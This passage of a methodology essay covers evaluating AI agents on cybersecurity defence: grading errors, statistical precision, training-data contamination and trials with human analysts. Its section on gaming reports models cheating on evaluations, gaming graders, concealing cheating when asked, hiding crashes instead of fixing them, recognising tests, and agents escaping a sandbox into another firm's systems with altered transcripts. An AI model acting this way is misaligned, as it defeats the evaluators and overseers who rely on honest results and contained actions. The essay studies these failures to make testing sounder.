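These are the most extreme cases, and a tester who read a dozen of the replies would have caught the first two. The effects were often much smaller. The median difference was 1.3 points across the eight models for which two ways of extracting the answer disagreed. But a fault that lowers one model's score by four points is harder to notice than one that produces a score of zero, and is large enough to reverse many published comparisons.

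The audit covers question-and-answer tests, mostly multiple choice, and Berriche and colleagues did not check whether the faults carry over to other fields. They also did not test agents, whose pipelines have more steps, including calling tools and shortening query results. They warn that their harness is one defensible set of choices, not the correct one. They could not reproduce 44 of the 72 settings they examined from the benchmarks' documentation alone, so readers often cannot tell which choices produced a score.

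A tester who saves every raw reply can rescore them with little effort if the extraction rule or the denominator turns out to be wrong. A reply that ended too early contains nothing to rescore, so fixing that fault requires a new run.

The answer key can also be wrong. Berriche and colleagues took 998 questions on which most models disagreed with the key and had an automated checker look them up in authoritative sources. The checker confirmed errors in the key for 238 of them, or 24%. These questions were chosen because their answers looked suspect, so the error rate across all questions should be much lower.

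### When a model does the marking

A program can compare two internet addresses, but it cannot easily judge whether an incident report identifies the root cause. Many testers give that job to another language model. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe such a grader by two numbers. Its sensitivity is the share of right answers that it accepts, and its specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The score it produces is, on average:

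measured score = true score × sensitivity + (1 − true score) × (1 − specificity)

Lee and colleagues use the example of a grader with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, which accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. With this grader, an agent whose true score is 40% gets 36 points for right answers and 18 for wrong ones, a total of 54%. An agent with a true score of 90% gets 84%. The grader therefore shrinks the gap between them from 50 points to 30 by raising the weak agent's score and lowering the strong agent's.

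If the tester knows the two rates, the formula can run backwards:

true score = (measured score + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the weaker agent this gives (0.54 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60 = 40%. To estimate the rates, people have to mark a fairly large sample of answers by hand. With 100 right and 100 wrong answers in the sample, the corrected 40% would have a margin of error of about 10 points either way, even if the agent had answered an unlimited number of questions.

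A hand check of 163 of GPT-4o's marks on ExCyTIn-Bench found no errors, but it leaves some doubt about the grader's accuracy. The agent had submitted nothing in 31 of those cases, which left 56 right answers and 76 wrong ones. With no errors in 56 cases, GPT-4o could still be rejecting up to about 5% of right answers. The answers were also easy to grade, since each was a single string such as an account name, so the result is weak evidence of how well GPT-4o would grade a ten-page report.

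A grader that works well on one model's answers may do worse on another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this with school and university questions, measuring the grader by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect marking. On biology questions, the grader Mistral Large scored 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 and only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3. Applying the same correction for grader error to both models could produce a confident result in favour of the wrong one. The hand-marked sample should therefore include answers from every model in the comparison, and the markers should not know which model wrote each answer.

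Agreement between two language models is weaker evidence that a grader is accurate than agreement between the grader and people. Berriche and colleagues report that a second model agreed with their grader on 99.6% of verdicts. This suggests that the choice between those two graders hardly mattered, but two language models can make the same mistake.

### How precise the score is

Even a perfectly marked test covers only a sample of the questions the tester could have asked. The standard error describes how much the score would typically vary from one sample to another. For a score p on n independent questions, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way.

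BOTS v1 has 31 scored questions. If an agent gets 90% of them right and the questions are independent, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/31), or 5.4 points. The 95% interval is then about plus or minus 11 points, or 79% to 101%, but accuracy can't exceed 100%. If an agent got all 31 right, the interval would have zero width, which would wrongly imply that its true accuracy is certain to be 100%.

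These problems arise because the formula was designed for large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests and found that the formula usually gives intervals that are too narrow. Even with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, each a few lines of code. For 28 right answers out of 31, the Wilson interval runs from 75% to 97%. For 31 out of 31, it runs from 89% to 100%.

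Putting the 93 attempts at BOTS v1 into the formula, instead of the 31 questions, would make the interval much too narrow, because repeating a question does not create a new one. Miller recommends averaging the attempts at each question first, then calculating the standard error across the questions. In his example, where questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, collecting four answers per question instead of one halves the variance, but no number of repeats can remove more than two thirds of it, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

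The formula also assumes that the questions are independent, and questions about one attack are not. Survey statisticians handle such clusters with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a paper on cultural values in language models, gives as:

design effect = 1 + correlation × (average cluster size − 1)

ExCyTIn-Bench's test set has 589 questions about eight attacks, or about 74 per attack. If the correlation between questions about the same attack is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 0.1 × 72.6 = 8.3, and the 589 questions give about as much information as 71 independent ones. For an agent that scores 56%, this raises the standard error from 2.0 percentage points to 5.9.

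More questions about the same attacks would barely reduce the uncertainty. If the team used all 7,542 questions that its graphs can yield, they would be equivalent to 79 independent questions, compared with 71 for the original 589. If it spread the original 589 over 16 attacks, they would be equivalent to about 129.

The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, but it can be checked against the average rewards that Wu and colleagues publish for each attack. Claude Opus 4.5's average of 0.606 has a standard error of at most 0.020 if the questions are independent, but about 0.043 when calculated from the differences between attacks. The correlation here therefore seems to be nearer 0.04 than 0.1, though clustering still doubles the uncertainty. Because ExCyTIn-Bench has only eight attacks, each treated as a cluster, the 95% interval also needs a multiplier larger than 1.96 and runs from roughly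 0.50 to 0.71. Even that interval may be too narrow, since *GYROval* cites a common minimum of about 50 clusters for such calculations. BOTS v1 has only two attacks, too few to usefully estimate how scores vary between attacks.

Comparisons between two models are more precise than single scores, because both models face the same attacks and tend to score low on the same ones. Opus 4.5 beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 on all eight attacks, and its lead of 0.12 is much larger than the noise. Its lead over GPT-5.1 was only 0.024, with a standard error of about 0.018. Opus 4.5 did better on five attacks and worse on three, so the test doesn't show which of those two models is better.

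Comparing many models can also produce false differences. Ten equally good models form 45 pairs, and at the usual 5% threshold about two will appear to differ by chance. *evalci* (2026), a free Python library, corrects for multiple comparisons. It can also calculate clustered errors and estimate how many questions a comparison will need.

### Whether a bigger budget helps

Kassianik and colleagues conclude that extra spending helps agents more with attack than with defence. They estimated what each agent would have scored under a cap of $0.80 per attempt by taking completed runs and counting every attempt that cost more as a failure. This is fair because the agents did not know their budget, so a lower cap would not have changed how they worked before reaching it.

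| Model | Cybench (attack), $0.80 cap | Cybench, full run | BOTS v1 (defence), $0.80 cap | BOTS v1, full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 91.3% | 93.9% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 74.1% | 81.0% |

Opus 4.8 gained 18.8 points on the offensive tasks (95% interval 10.3 to 29.1) and 2.6 on the defensive ones (0.0 to 7.1). DeepSeek v4 Flash gained 10.3 points on the offensive tasks and none on the defensive ones. According to the team, the gap arises because extra spending in a hacking challenge pays for more exploration and more recoveries from false starts, whereas in a log investigation it often pays for more searches after the agent has already missed the important field.

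GPT-5.5 shows the opposite pattern, gaining more on defence (6.9 points) than on attack (2.6). Much of the contrast also comes from how much room each model had to improve. Opus 4.8 already scored 91.3% on BOTS v1 with the low cap, so it could gain at most 8.7 points. It recovered about 30% of the points it was missing there and 42% of those it was missing on Cybench. For GPT-5.5, the shares were 27% on defence and about 30% on attack. Only DeepSeek v4 Flash, with 43% on attack and none on defence, clearly fits the conclusion.

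When the team doubled DeepSeek v4 Flash's spending cap on BOTS v1 from $2.10 to $4.20, the score rose from 73.0% to 73.9%. The interval for the change ran from a loss of 4.9 points to a gain of 6.9. The number of right answers fell from 77 to 76 of 93, and the gain in score came from hints and the point values of the questions.

Doubling the cap did not increase spending. The whole run cost $43.50 with the lower cap and $39.29 with the higher one, or less than 50 cents per attempt in both cases. In the first run, no attempt that cost more than $0.80 earned any points. This agent therefore had little use for a larger allowance, at least in a harness that also stopped it after 250 messages. The comparison does not show what would happen if an agent actually spent twice as much on an investigation. To test that, an evaluator would need a harness that made the agent keep working, for example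 by having it check its answer against a second log source before submitting.

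## Checking whether the model already knew the answers

An agent may answer a question about an attack correctly because the answer was in the model's training data, a problem evaluators call contamination. A contaminated score can be precise and repeatable but still poorly predict how the agent would handle a new attack.

### How tests get into training data

Developers train models on vast collections of web pages and code, and security researchers publish plenty of both. Splunk released the BOTS v1 dataset in 2017, hacking contestants post write-ups explaining how they reached each answer, and security companies publish detailed reports on intrusions and software flaws. Testers build exercises from all of this material.

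Some developers deliberately train on write-ups. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) describes a version of the model Qwen3-32B that gained 13.1 percentage points across three hacking benchmarks after such training. Part of the gain may be real skill, since people also learn from worked solutions, but the benchmark scores alone can't show how much.

Evertz and colleagues reviewed 72 security papers and found that 47 had a leakage problem or probably had one. Only ten of those 47 discussed it. For 27 of the 47, the reviewers had no direct evidence and typically inferred leakage because the test data was public before the model's training ended.

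Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, distinguish five kinds of information that can give an answer away:

- the test question itself, in any wording;
- the source from which the tester wrote the question, such as an incident report;
- facts that came out later, such as the name of an attacker who was unknown when the tester wrote the question;
- many similar questions, from which the model learns the pattern;
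- answers that the agent finds while taking the test.

Keeping the test private prevents a model from being trained on the test itself, but not on the documents used to determine the correct answers. This is a particular problem in cybersecurity, where those documents are often public. For example, a model trained on one of the published reports behind APTInvestBench could describe the attacker's steps without access to the logs.

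Angulo and colleagues reviewed 38 system cards, benchmark papers and evaluation reports, and found that only 5% fully described their controls for leaked test questions and none covered all five kinds.

### Why a newer version may score higher

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date its training data ends. *LibEvoBench* (2026) gives August 2025 for GPT-5.4 and December 2025 for GPT-5.5. CyberSOCEval came out between the two, in September 2025. If GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5.4 on it, the newer model might be better at malware analysis, or its training data might have included the questions. The problem grows as new models are released with later cutoffs. *BioStudyBench* (2026) gives 30 April 2026 for GPT-6 Astra and June 2026 for Claude Opus 5.5.

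Models can forecast events before their cutoffs much more accurately than events after them. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) compared the two using an error score on which 0 is perfect and always answering "50%" gets 0.25. The models averaged 0.11 for events before their cutoffs and 0.24 for events after. Human forecasters found the two sets about equally hard (0.232 and 0.243). The errors jumped in September 2024 for GPT-5.1 and in January 2025 for DeepSeek-V3.2, matching their cutoffs. A question about an event in October 2024 would therefore have favoured DeepSeek-V3.2, even if GPT-5.1 was just as good at forecasting.

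The same thing could happen in a defensive test. Suppose two versions of a model can each solve 60 of 100 questions from the logs, but the newer one also remembers 30 of the answers. If those 30 are spread evenly over easy and hard questions, they include the answers to 12 of the 40 questions it could not solve. It scores 72, and a reader would mistake the 12 points gained from memory for an improvement in investigation.

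A cutoff date is only a rough guide to what a model has learned. *LibEvoBench* tested models on software libraries and found that they did worse on recent versions, even those released well before the cutoff. It attributes this to how little code using those versions had accumulated by training time. A model may therefore have learned much less about a benchmark published a month before its cutoff than about one that people had discussed for nine years.

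### Answering without the logs

The most direct check is a no-tools control, in which the model gets the questions but not the evidence. Kassianik and colleagues ran two such controls on BOTS v1. The model saw only the question in the first, and in the second it also saw the earlier questions and answers that agents receive in the full test. The last column shows the full score minus the score on the second control.

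| Model | Question alone | With earlier questions and answers | Full score minus second control |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.9% | 62.1% | 18.9 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.5% | 77.2% | 14.2 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.0% | 74.8% | 19.1 points |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18.4% | 39.3% | 52.8 points |
| Claude Fable 5 | 14.6% | 19.9% | 68.5 points |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.1% | 18.9% | 64.8 points |

Three of the models earned about half the points without opening a log. The earlier answers raised every score, perhaps because they helped the model recall what it had memorized, but also because it could reason from them. For example, a model given the name of the ransomware can use general knowledge about it, as a human analyst would.

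The last column can understate a model's investigative skill, because the subtraction removes remembered answers that the model could also have found in the logs. In the invented example, subtracting the 30 remembered answers from 72 leaves 42, so the newer version looks much worse than the older one, though they are equally good. Judged by this column, GPT-5.6 Luna would be more than three times as good as Claude Opus 4.8, which beat it in the full test. Opus 4.8 could not have got more than 25.2 points in the column even with a perfect full score.

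The difference between a model's scores with and without tools is still useful as a lower limit on how much of its score came from using them. Claude Fable 5 earned 19.9% of the available points without tools and 88.4% with them, so at least 68.5% of the points came from using the tools, leaving aside variation between runs. For Opus 4.8 the lower limit is 19.1%, and the true figure could be anywhere from there to its full score of 93.9%. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) takes the strict view that once a benchmark is in a model's training data, the model's results on it no longer measure capability. That view is too strict for Fable 5, but it is close to right if Opus 4.8's score is meant to measure investigation.

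These controls also have weaknesses. Each is a single run on 31 questions, so a score of 50% has a margin of error of roughly 18 points. The paper does not state whether the models got hints after wrong answers, as they did in the full test. A low score also does not rule out that a model already knew the answers. A model that is reluctant to guess will do badly whatever it remembers, and one that can't recall an address unprompted may still recognise it in a query result.

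Execution records can help show whether a model already knew the answer to an individual question. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026) describes models that invented a session with the target system, including its results, and gave a memorised answer without accessing the system. Kassianik and colleagues suggest an answer-before-query check, which could catch an agent that names the right address before any search has returned it.

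### Leaking a test on purpose

Evertz and colleagues measured how much leakage can inflate a score by deliberately training models on test data. They used three public datasets of program functions, Devign, DiverseVul and PrimeVul, in which the task is to tell vulnerable functions from safe ones. For each dataset, they trained a small model, CodeT5+, on 60% of the data and tested it on an unseen 20%. They then trained five more copies, adding 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or all of the test set to the training data. Leaking 20% of the test set raised F1 by 0.08 to 0.11, and F1 kept rising almost linearly as they leaked more.

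The experiment shows that partial leakage is enough to distort a comparison, but we can't use it to work out how much to deduct from a commercial model's score. CodeT5+ was trained on the leaked answers ten times, in training designed for exactly this task, while a large model may see a test only once among trillions of other words.

The team also looked for signs that seven larger models had memorised PrimeVul. It gave them the first half of each of 100 functions and 100 commit messages (programmers' notes on their changes) and asked for the rest. No model completed any of them, even when the team accepted a 75% overlap in words. Evertz and colleagues conclude that leakage is unlikely in this case.

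That conclusion is a little too strong, because a model may have learned that a function is vulnerable without being able to recite its code. The team also searched the web archives listed in the GPT-3 paper for the projects and found none of them, but that paper dates from 2020, years before the models they tested came out.

### Comparing old and new incidents

Another check is to compare a model's scores on incidents from before and after its training cutoff. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (Huang, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) did this with repairs to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Gemini 3 Pro had ten attempts at each of 534 bugs. It produced a patch equivalent to the developers' own for 33.0% of the bugs fixed before its cutoff and 26.3% of those fixed after. The abstract reports a relative advantage of "up to 25%". The absolute gap is under 7 percentage points, with a 95%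 interval from about −1 to 15, so it could be due to chance.

*Patch-to-PoC* (2026), a study of 100 Linux kernel vulnerabilities, seems to contradict this result. It concluded that the training cutoff made no difference, with success rates of 58.6% before it and 52.4% after. But that 6-point gap is almost the same size as the one Huang and colleagues call significant. With only 100 cases, the confidence interval for the gap runs from about −14 to 26 points, so the study can't rule out a large effect. Neither paper shows how much kernel results depend on the model remembering the answers.

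Scores can also hold steady after a model's training cutoff because of how the tester wrote the questions. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*, had a language model write 1,643 questions based on mathematics and physics papers. Eight models did no worse on questions from papers published after their cutoffs. When the team instead blanked out words in the papers' abstracts, scores usually fell after the cutoff, by 3.5 to 5.3 points in one set of three models. The earlier papers had probably been in the training data, but the rewritten questions didn't lead the models to recall them. Language models also drafted the questions in CyberSOCEval and ExCyTIn-Bench, so comparing scores from before and after the cutoff on those tests might show no drop even if the models had trained on the sources.

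### Remedies and what they miss

**Renaming.** New names, like those in the Cyber Defense Benchmark, make recall harder. *When Names Disappear* (2025) found that variable names in programs can trigger memorised answers. The renaming has to be consistent. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) distinguishes giving each name one replacement throughout a program from giving it a new one each time it appears, which destroys the links between the parts. If the engineer's laptop had a different name in every log table, nobody could follow the attacker, and scores would fall for reasons unrelated to memory.

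Even consistent renaming can remove legitimate clues that a human analyst would also use. In *Bridging Expert Reasoning and LLM Detection* (2026), a detector of malicious software packages lost 6 points when random strings replaced names such as "execute_backdoor". Renaming also leaves the order of events intact, and a model may recognise a famous attack from that alone.

Work by Zhang and colleagues suggests that thoroughly rewording a question can keep a model from recalling the answer. But rewording may also make the question easier or harder, as it did in SIABench, so a change in score is hard to interpret. Telling the model to ignore what it knows is a poor substitute, and *BioStudyBench* rejects this method because models still use later knowledge.

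**Private tests.** A private test's questions stay off the web, but the public sources they came from are still there. Outsiders can't check a private test for errors, and anyone who runs it on a hosted model sends the questions to the provider. If a test will be made public, its author can include a unique marker string to help detect later leaks. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that the string has to be added before publication, so it can't help with BOTS v1.

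**New incidents.** A model can't have memorised an attack that happened after its training ended. The tester has to date each incident by its earliest public trace, though, because a fix may appear in a project's code weeks before the official warning. *BioStudyBench*, which has the same problem with medical studies, dropped 95 candidates because earlier drafts were already online. New incidents are scarce. *Revisiting Vulnerability Patch Localization* (2025) had only 25 vulnerabilities from after the cutoff, and a score of 50% on 25 tasks has a margin of error of about 20 points. Testers also need a new set when the next model comes out, which is why Huang and colleagues built a system that collects new kernel bugs every week.

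In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) entered agents in live hacking contests. The agents solved 6.3% of the challenges, compared with 14.4% on an older public set. Remembered answers may explain part of the gap, but the contests were different, and the new challenges may also have been harder.

**Matched replacements.** A tester can write a new test as similar as possible to the old one and give both to the same models. Kassianik and colleagues mention this approach, which they call "retroactive holdouts". It works especially well for comparing versions of a model. In the invented results below, the older version's training cutoff precedes both tests, so its equal scores suggest they are equally hard.

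| | Old test | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Older version | 60% | 60% |
| Newer version | 75% | 66% |

The newer version gained 15 points on the old test but only 6 on the replacement, so about 9 points of the gain probably came from exposure to the old test. But if each test had 100 questions and a fifth of the results changed between versions, the margin of error on those 9 points would be about 12 points. To replace BOTS v1, a tester would have to stage two new attacks and write 31 questions about them, and 31 questions would still be too few. The method takes a lot of work, but it is the only one of the five that directly estimates how much of an improvement is real.

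### Gaming the test and recognising it

An agent can also find the answers during the test. In the *CTFusion* study, Lee and colleagues gave an agent web search, and its score on the public set rose from 12.6% to 24.1%. Some of its answers came straight from published solutions. A cutoff date doesn't prevent this, because the agent can find a solution posted yesterday.

A model can also satisfy the grader without doing the task. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched old test records at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation for both problems. Successes due to cheating made up at least 0.1% to 4.8% of the records, depending on the benchmark and the type of cheating. The highest figure was for gaming the grader in an internal vulnerability test.

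Models try to cheat more often than they succeed. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) checked its tests of hacking skill in July 2026, and its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model checked had tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the rate for GPT-5.4 at 14.1%. More capable models did not consistently cheat more. AISI reads transcripts by hand before it publishes scores, and believes that undetected cheating did not inflate them. Asking the models whether they had cheated was unreliable, because they often did not admit it and their written reasoning often left it out.

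Transcripts can also be unreliable. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment and into another company's systems. Angulo and colleagues note that some of the transcripts had been altered, so testers also need monitoring that agents can't reach.

Most of this evidence comes from offensive tests, but defensive tests use graders too. Huang and colleagues let agents check whether a kernel still crashed after the agents had patched it. The share of patches that stopped the crash rose from 58% to 75%, while the share equivalent to the developers' fix stayed at 15%. Some of the additional patches may have been good alternatives, but the team found that others only hid the crash.

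A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Angulo and colleagues distinguish this from contamination, since the model gains no information about the answer and keeping the questions secret would not prevent it. An agent that recognises a fictional company from a well-known exercise can assume there is an attack to find, and may search longer than it would when handling routine alerts. One way to check is to stage the same intrusion under realistic names, mix it with harmless cases, and see whether the agent still investigates as thoroughly.

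## Running trials with human analysts over weeks or months

Many firms will give a model to their analysts instead of letting it work alone, and the team may still perform poorly even if the model does well on its own. An analyst may ignore correct advice, follow wrong advice, or spend longer checking the advice than the job would have taken without it. To measure these effects, researchers have to compare analysts who work with a model with those who work without one.

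### Random assignment

A randomised trial assigns analysts by chance to work with or without the model, so any other differences between the groups are random. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) used this design to test a Microsoft agent that sorts emails reported by employees as suspicious. Bono works for Microsoft. The paper names the product but not the model version behind it.

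The results cover 167 outside security analysts, after Bono dropped 13 with very low scores. Each analyst judged 25 emails, five of them malicious, and earned more for being fast and accurate. There were three groups:

- The control group (52 people) got the emails in random order and had no AI.
- The aware group (56) got the emails the agent had flagged at the front of the queue, and could read its verdicts and explanations.
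- The blind group (59) got the emails in the same order as the aware group, but did not know that an agent had sorted them.

The agent made no mistakes on the 93 real emails in the pool, so Bono added wrong verdicts to each queue, marking one malicious email "not malicious" and one harmless email "malicious". He told the aware group that "not malicious" verdicts were right about 95% of the time.

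| Email | Agent's verdict | Wrong answers, aware group | Wrong answers, control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | 12% | 18% |
| Harmless | Not malicious | 14% | 35% |
| Harmless | Malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Malicious | Not malicious | 46% | 17% |

Only the second and fourth rows show a statistically significant difference. The agent's correct all-clears prevented many false alarms, but its wrong ones led analysts to miss attacks they would probably have caught alone. Reporting only average accuracy would have hidden both effects.

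Bono's headline result, that analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, is a calculation for a workflow the trial did not use, in which the agent closes every email it considers harmless and analysts read only the rest. It assumes that the agent makes no mistakes and about 12% of reported emails are malicious. If instead 20% are malicious, the agent catches 80% of those, and 80% of its flags are correct, the factor falls to 3.1. In the trial itself, analysts read every email, and the aware group took 50.5 minutes compared with 56.9 for the control group, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.47). The paper's table labels its times as seconds per email, but they add up only if they are minutes and the last column covers the whole queue.

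If the agent misses 20 of every 100 malicious emails, nobody reads those 20 in the faster workflow. The aware group caught 54% of the attacks that the agent had cleared, so analysts who read the closed emails would catch about 11 of the 20. With 12% of emails malicious and 1.8 minutes per email, that would take about 22 hours, or two hours for each extra attack caught. Bono sees little benefit in having analysts read these emails, but a bank might think it worth the time.

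Bono also reports no significant change in recall under this workflow with the less accurate agent. Recall fell by 4 percentage points after adjustment for experience, and the p-value implies a 95% interval from a fall of about 15 points to a rise of about 8. The trial therefore can't show that recall stays within the 3 points he suggests as acceptable.

Microsoft had run similar trials before. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Microsoft Copilot for Security*, Edelman, Bono and colleagues tested an earlier assistant on four tasks, including summarising an incident and analysing a script. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, a 2026 survey, reports that 149 novices were 25.9% faster and 7% more accurate with the assistant. It also notes that Microsoft was evaluating its own product, that the trial was not blinded, and that no independent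 team has replicated it.

The Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry body, ran a trial with Dropzone AI, which sells an AI investigation platform. In July and August 2025 it randomly assigned 148 people to investigate two alerts with or without the platform. Those with the platform were 45% faster and 22% more accurate on the first alert, and 61% faster and 29% more accurate on the second. Dropzone supported the project, though the Alliance says the company had no influence on the content. The Alliance did not name a model in its announcement.

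The gap may have widened because people learned to use the platform, because the manual group got tired, or because the second alert suited the platform better. With only two alerts, the trial can't separate these explanations. All 148 people investigated the same two alerts, so the trial also provides little evidence about other alerts, though it provides more about other analysts.

### Having each analyst work both ways

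In a crossover trial, every participant works once with the model and once without it. Analysts differ greatly in skill, so comparing each analyst's results under the two conditions removes much of the noise. Analysts would remember a case they had already investigated, so the researchers need different cases of equal difficulty.

*Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) used this design to study reverse engineering. During 2024 and 2025, 24 novices and 24 experts each analysed two programs, with a model available for one of them, chosen at random. They could pick GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini Pro, so the results come from a mix of models, all now old. Each participant explained in writing how to get at a secret in the program, and two researchers scored the explanation out of 8.

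The main outcome was points per minute. Novices averaged 0.04 without a model and 0.07 with one, an improvement of about 98% based on the unrounded averages (p = 0.03). Experts did not improve significantly, and false suggestions about vulnerabilities misled some of them. A firm that tested an assistant only on its junior staff could therefore overestimate what its senior staff would gain.

Points per minute can reward people for stopping early. Someone who scores 2 points in 20 minutes (0.10 per minute) ranks above someone who scores 6 in 75 minutes (0.08), although most firms would prefer the second analysis. The two programs may also have differed in difficulty. They were similar in length and complexity, but both novices and experts scored on average more than a point lower on the second. Random assignment stops this difference from systematically favouring either condition, but the difference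 still adds noise. The team also used statistical tests designed for separate groups of people, which lost much of the precision that a crossover can provide.

The order of conditions also matters, since people may learn something from the model in the first case and use it in the second. A common remedy is to vary the order between participants. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026), 24 participants each triaged 16 alerts under four styles of AI explanation, and the order of the styles rotated from one participant to the next. The experiment compared the styles with each other and had no condition without AI. *Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations* (2026) recommends a crossover trial with matched tasks that includes manual work, followed by a supervised pilot on real cases and then limited use in production.

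### Comparing before and after

A working SOC may be unwilling to withhold a tool from half its analysts. The simplest alternative is to measure the team before and after it gets the tool, but anything else that changes in the meantime will affect the result.

Suppose that in spring, half of the invented firm's alerts are routine and take 10 minutes each, and the other half are complex and take 40, so the average is 25 minutes. The firm introduces an assistant in summer, and by autumn 80% of its alerts are routine. Even if the assistant saves no time, the average falls to 16 minutes, an apparent saving of 36%. The firm can correct for this by comparing routine alerts with routine alerts, provided it sorts them by the same rules in both periods. Analysts might also have got faster without the assistant, which is hard to correct for.

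Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, encountered most of these problems in a university SOC. Two of the researchers worked there as analysts for 14 months and built an agent that gathers evidence for a ticket and drafts the report. For the last four months they offered it to experienced colleagues, most of them students. The detailed analysis covers 108 tickets from 29 April to 31 July 2026, and three of the six analysts handled 100 of them. The agent mostly used GLM-4.7-Flash, an open-weight model run on a machine inside the SOC. American public research funders paid for the work.

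Banstola and colleagues estimate that the agent saved its three main users 30% to 50% of their time. They timed the assisted tickets but had no timings for manual ones, so they relied on the analysts' own estimates.

| Analyst | Median time with the agent | Analyst's estimate without it |
|---|---|---|
| A2 | 9.9 minutes | 10 to 20 minutes |
| A3 | 7.6 minutes | About 15 minutes, up to an hour for a novel ticket |
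| A5 | 20.6 minutes | 8 minutes for a routine ticket, 20 to 30 for a complex one |

The first two rows are consistent with the agent saving time. The third could mean that it saved time or lost a lot of it, depending on how many of A5's tickets were complex. The clock also kept running when analysts were interrupted, which makes the agent look slower than it was. But analysts chose which tickets to give it, and may have picked the ones it handled well.

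The agent also changed during the study. On 28 May the team began attaching screenshots of the evidence to its drafts, because analysts didn't trust text alone. The median similarity between the agent's draft and the analyst's final report then rose from 50% to 96.7%. But only three tickets came before the change, so the team rightly treats the comparison as descriptive. Use of the agent grew from 1.4% of the SOC's tickets in the first four weeks to 47.9% in the last four, which is better evidence that analysts came to like the agent.

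Similarity measures whether analysts accepted the agent's work, and they can accept a mistake. They rejected many of its alarming conclusions, including its malicious verdicts on seven tickets that they closed as benign. But judging by the published counts, they agreed with all 38 of its benign verdicts. Those verdicts may all have been right, but nobody independently reinvestigated the tickets, and Bono's analysts tended to miss mistaken benign verdicts.

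### Watching live use

Observational studies record what analysts do with a tool in their ordinary work. In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) studied 45 analysts at eSentire, a company that monitors its customers' networks. Between 18 May 2023 and 7 March 2024, the analysts sent 3,090 usable queries to GPT-4, which the paper identifies as GPT-4-0613. They had volunteered for the pilot and could ask anything, as long as they didn't submit confidential data. The model had no access to the internet or the systems of the security operations centre (SOC). eSentire part-funded the study, along with the Australian research agency CSIRO.

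About 31% of the queries asked the model to explain or write commands, 22% were about writing and editing text, and 11% were about code. Analysts sent fewer than 10 queries a day in the first months and more than 30 a day in January and February 2024. One analyst sent about 600 of the queries, while 34 of the 45 analysts were light users. Thirteen analysts stopped using the model within a month or two, three of them after an apparent problem such as a refusal or two wrong answers in a row.

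Only about 4% of the queries asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts prefer to get evidence and decide for themselves. That may be true, but this model couldn't look at the logs, so its verdict would often have been of little use. Analysts with an agent that can investigate the alert might behave differently.

The study has no measurements of speed or accuracy. Its authors also acknowledge that some people may have used the model because it was new. The study shows which jobs a trial should include, but not whether the model helped with them. CSIRO plans a follow-up with two years of data and information about the analysts' experiences.

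Vendors' reports on live use often include performance figures. Help Net Security's *Analysts got 19 minutes back every hour* (2026) covers trials in which Stellar Cyber ran its triage software in customers' networks for 124 days. The software evaluated 138,475 alerts and closed 8,047 as false positives, or 64% of its verdicts. Analysts agreed with the software 99.7% of the time.

If that rate applies to all of the roughly 12,600 verdicts these figures imply, there were about 38 disagreements. It matters whether those were harmless alerts that the software escalated or attacks that it dismissed. The software and the analysts can also agree and both be wrong, and their agreement is weak evidence if the analysts saw the software's verdict before giving their own. To measure missed attacks, a customer could have a second analyst investigate a random sample of the closed alerts without seeing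 the verdict.

### What practitioners believe

Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. Most valued language models for repetitive jobs such as writing reports and summarising threat intelligence, but a majority rejected them for detecting attacks and analysing incidents. Practitioners usually complain about false alarms, but these interviewees worried more that colleagues would rely too much on the model and miss attacks. They blamed their own SOCs' lack of preparation more than the models, and they still wanted to adopt the technology, partly because competitors were adopting it.

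The interviews measure opinions, and because they ran over 16 months, the participants will have had different models in mind. But their worry about over-reliance fits the results of Bono's phishing trial. A firm can measure how often its own analysts would catch an agent's errors by planting some and counting how many they catch, as Bono did.

### How many cases a trial needs

Suppose the invented firm wants to know whether an assistant saves 20% of the time per alert. Times vary a lot, with a standard deviation of 50% of the mean. For two groups of equal size, the usual formula is:

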